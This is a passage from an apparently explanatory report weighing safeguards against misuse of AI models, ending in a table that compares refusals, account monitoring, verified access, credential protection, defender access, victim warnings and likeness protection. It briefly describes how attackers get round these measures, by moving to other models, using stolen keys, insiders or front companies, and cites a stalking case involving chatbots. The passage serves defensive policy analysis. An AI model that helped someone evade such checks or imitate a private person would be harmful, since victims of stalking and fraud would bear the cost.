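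A list of forbidden faces would mostly help public figures, since few private individuals would know to register. Letting users edit only pictures of themselves would protect other people, but the developer would have to compare faces and store sensitive data. A ban on all imitation would also block satire of politicians.

Text and voice models could apply a similar rule by refusing to imitate a private person in sexual conversations or give out that person's address. If the chatbots in the Massachusetts stalking case had followed that rule, the man could not have used them to invite strangers to the professor's home.

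Attackers switching to other models is likely to be a serious problem for these protections. A refusal by a general image model might stop a teenager acting on impulse, but not one who already uses an "undressing" app. The case for these protections is still inferred from how the abuse works, rather than based on a measured reduction in abuse.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Effect on opportunistic attackers | Effect on targeted attackers | Strength of evidence |
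|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusals and classifiers** | Hinder attacks that need a strong model, but simple fraud can move to another one | Can stop an attack that needs an ability no other model has, usually for a limited time | Good for blocking test tasks. The effect on crime is an inference. |
| **Account monitoring** | Can detect many unrelated victims in a short time | Can detect repeated interest in one victim and link new accounts to banned ones, but is weak against a stalker who asks little | Moderate. Developers have caught both kinds of attacker, but the value of counting victims is an inference. |
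| **Verified access** | Makes new accounts more expensive | Weak against insiders, front companies and people with genuine credentials | Good for the difference between access levels. The effect on each attacker is an inference. |
| **Protection of credentials** | Makes stolen keys less useful | Makes it harder to reach a restricted model through a vetted user | Moderate for the problem, from several cases. The benefit of the new rules is an inference. |
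| **Early access for defenders** | Removes many easy victims if people install the fixes, but doesn't help with weak passwords | Removes some routes, but leaves custom systems and employees exposed | Good for finding flaws, weak for the number fixed. The effect on attacks is an inference. |
| **Warnings to victims** | Often too late to prevent theft, but can limit later harm | Can cut short a long intrusion, but may endanger someone whose abuser reads their messages | Weak. Anthropic reports giving warnings but not their results, so both effects are inferences. |
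| **Protection of likenesses** | Could stop casual or mass production of sexual images on a protected model | Could deny a stalker one tool, but other apps remain available | Inference only |
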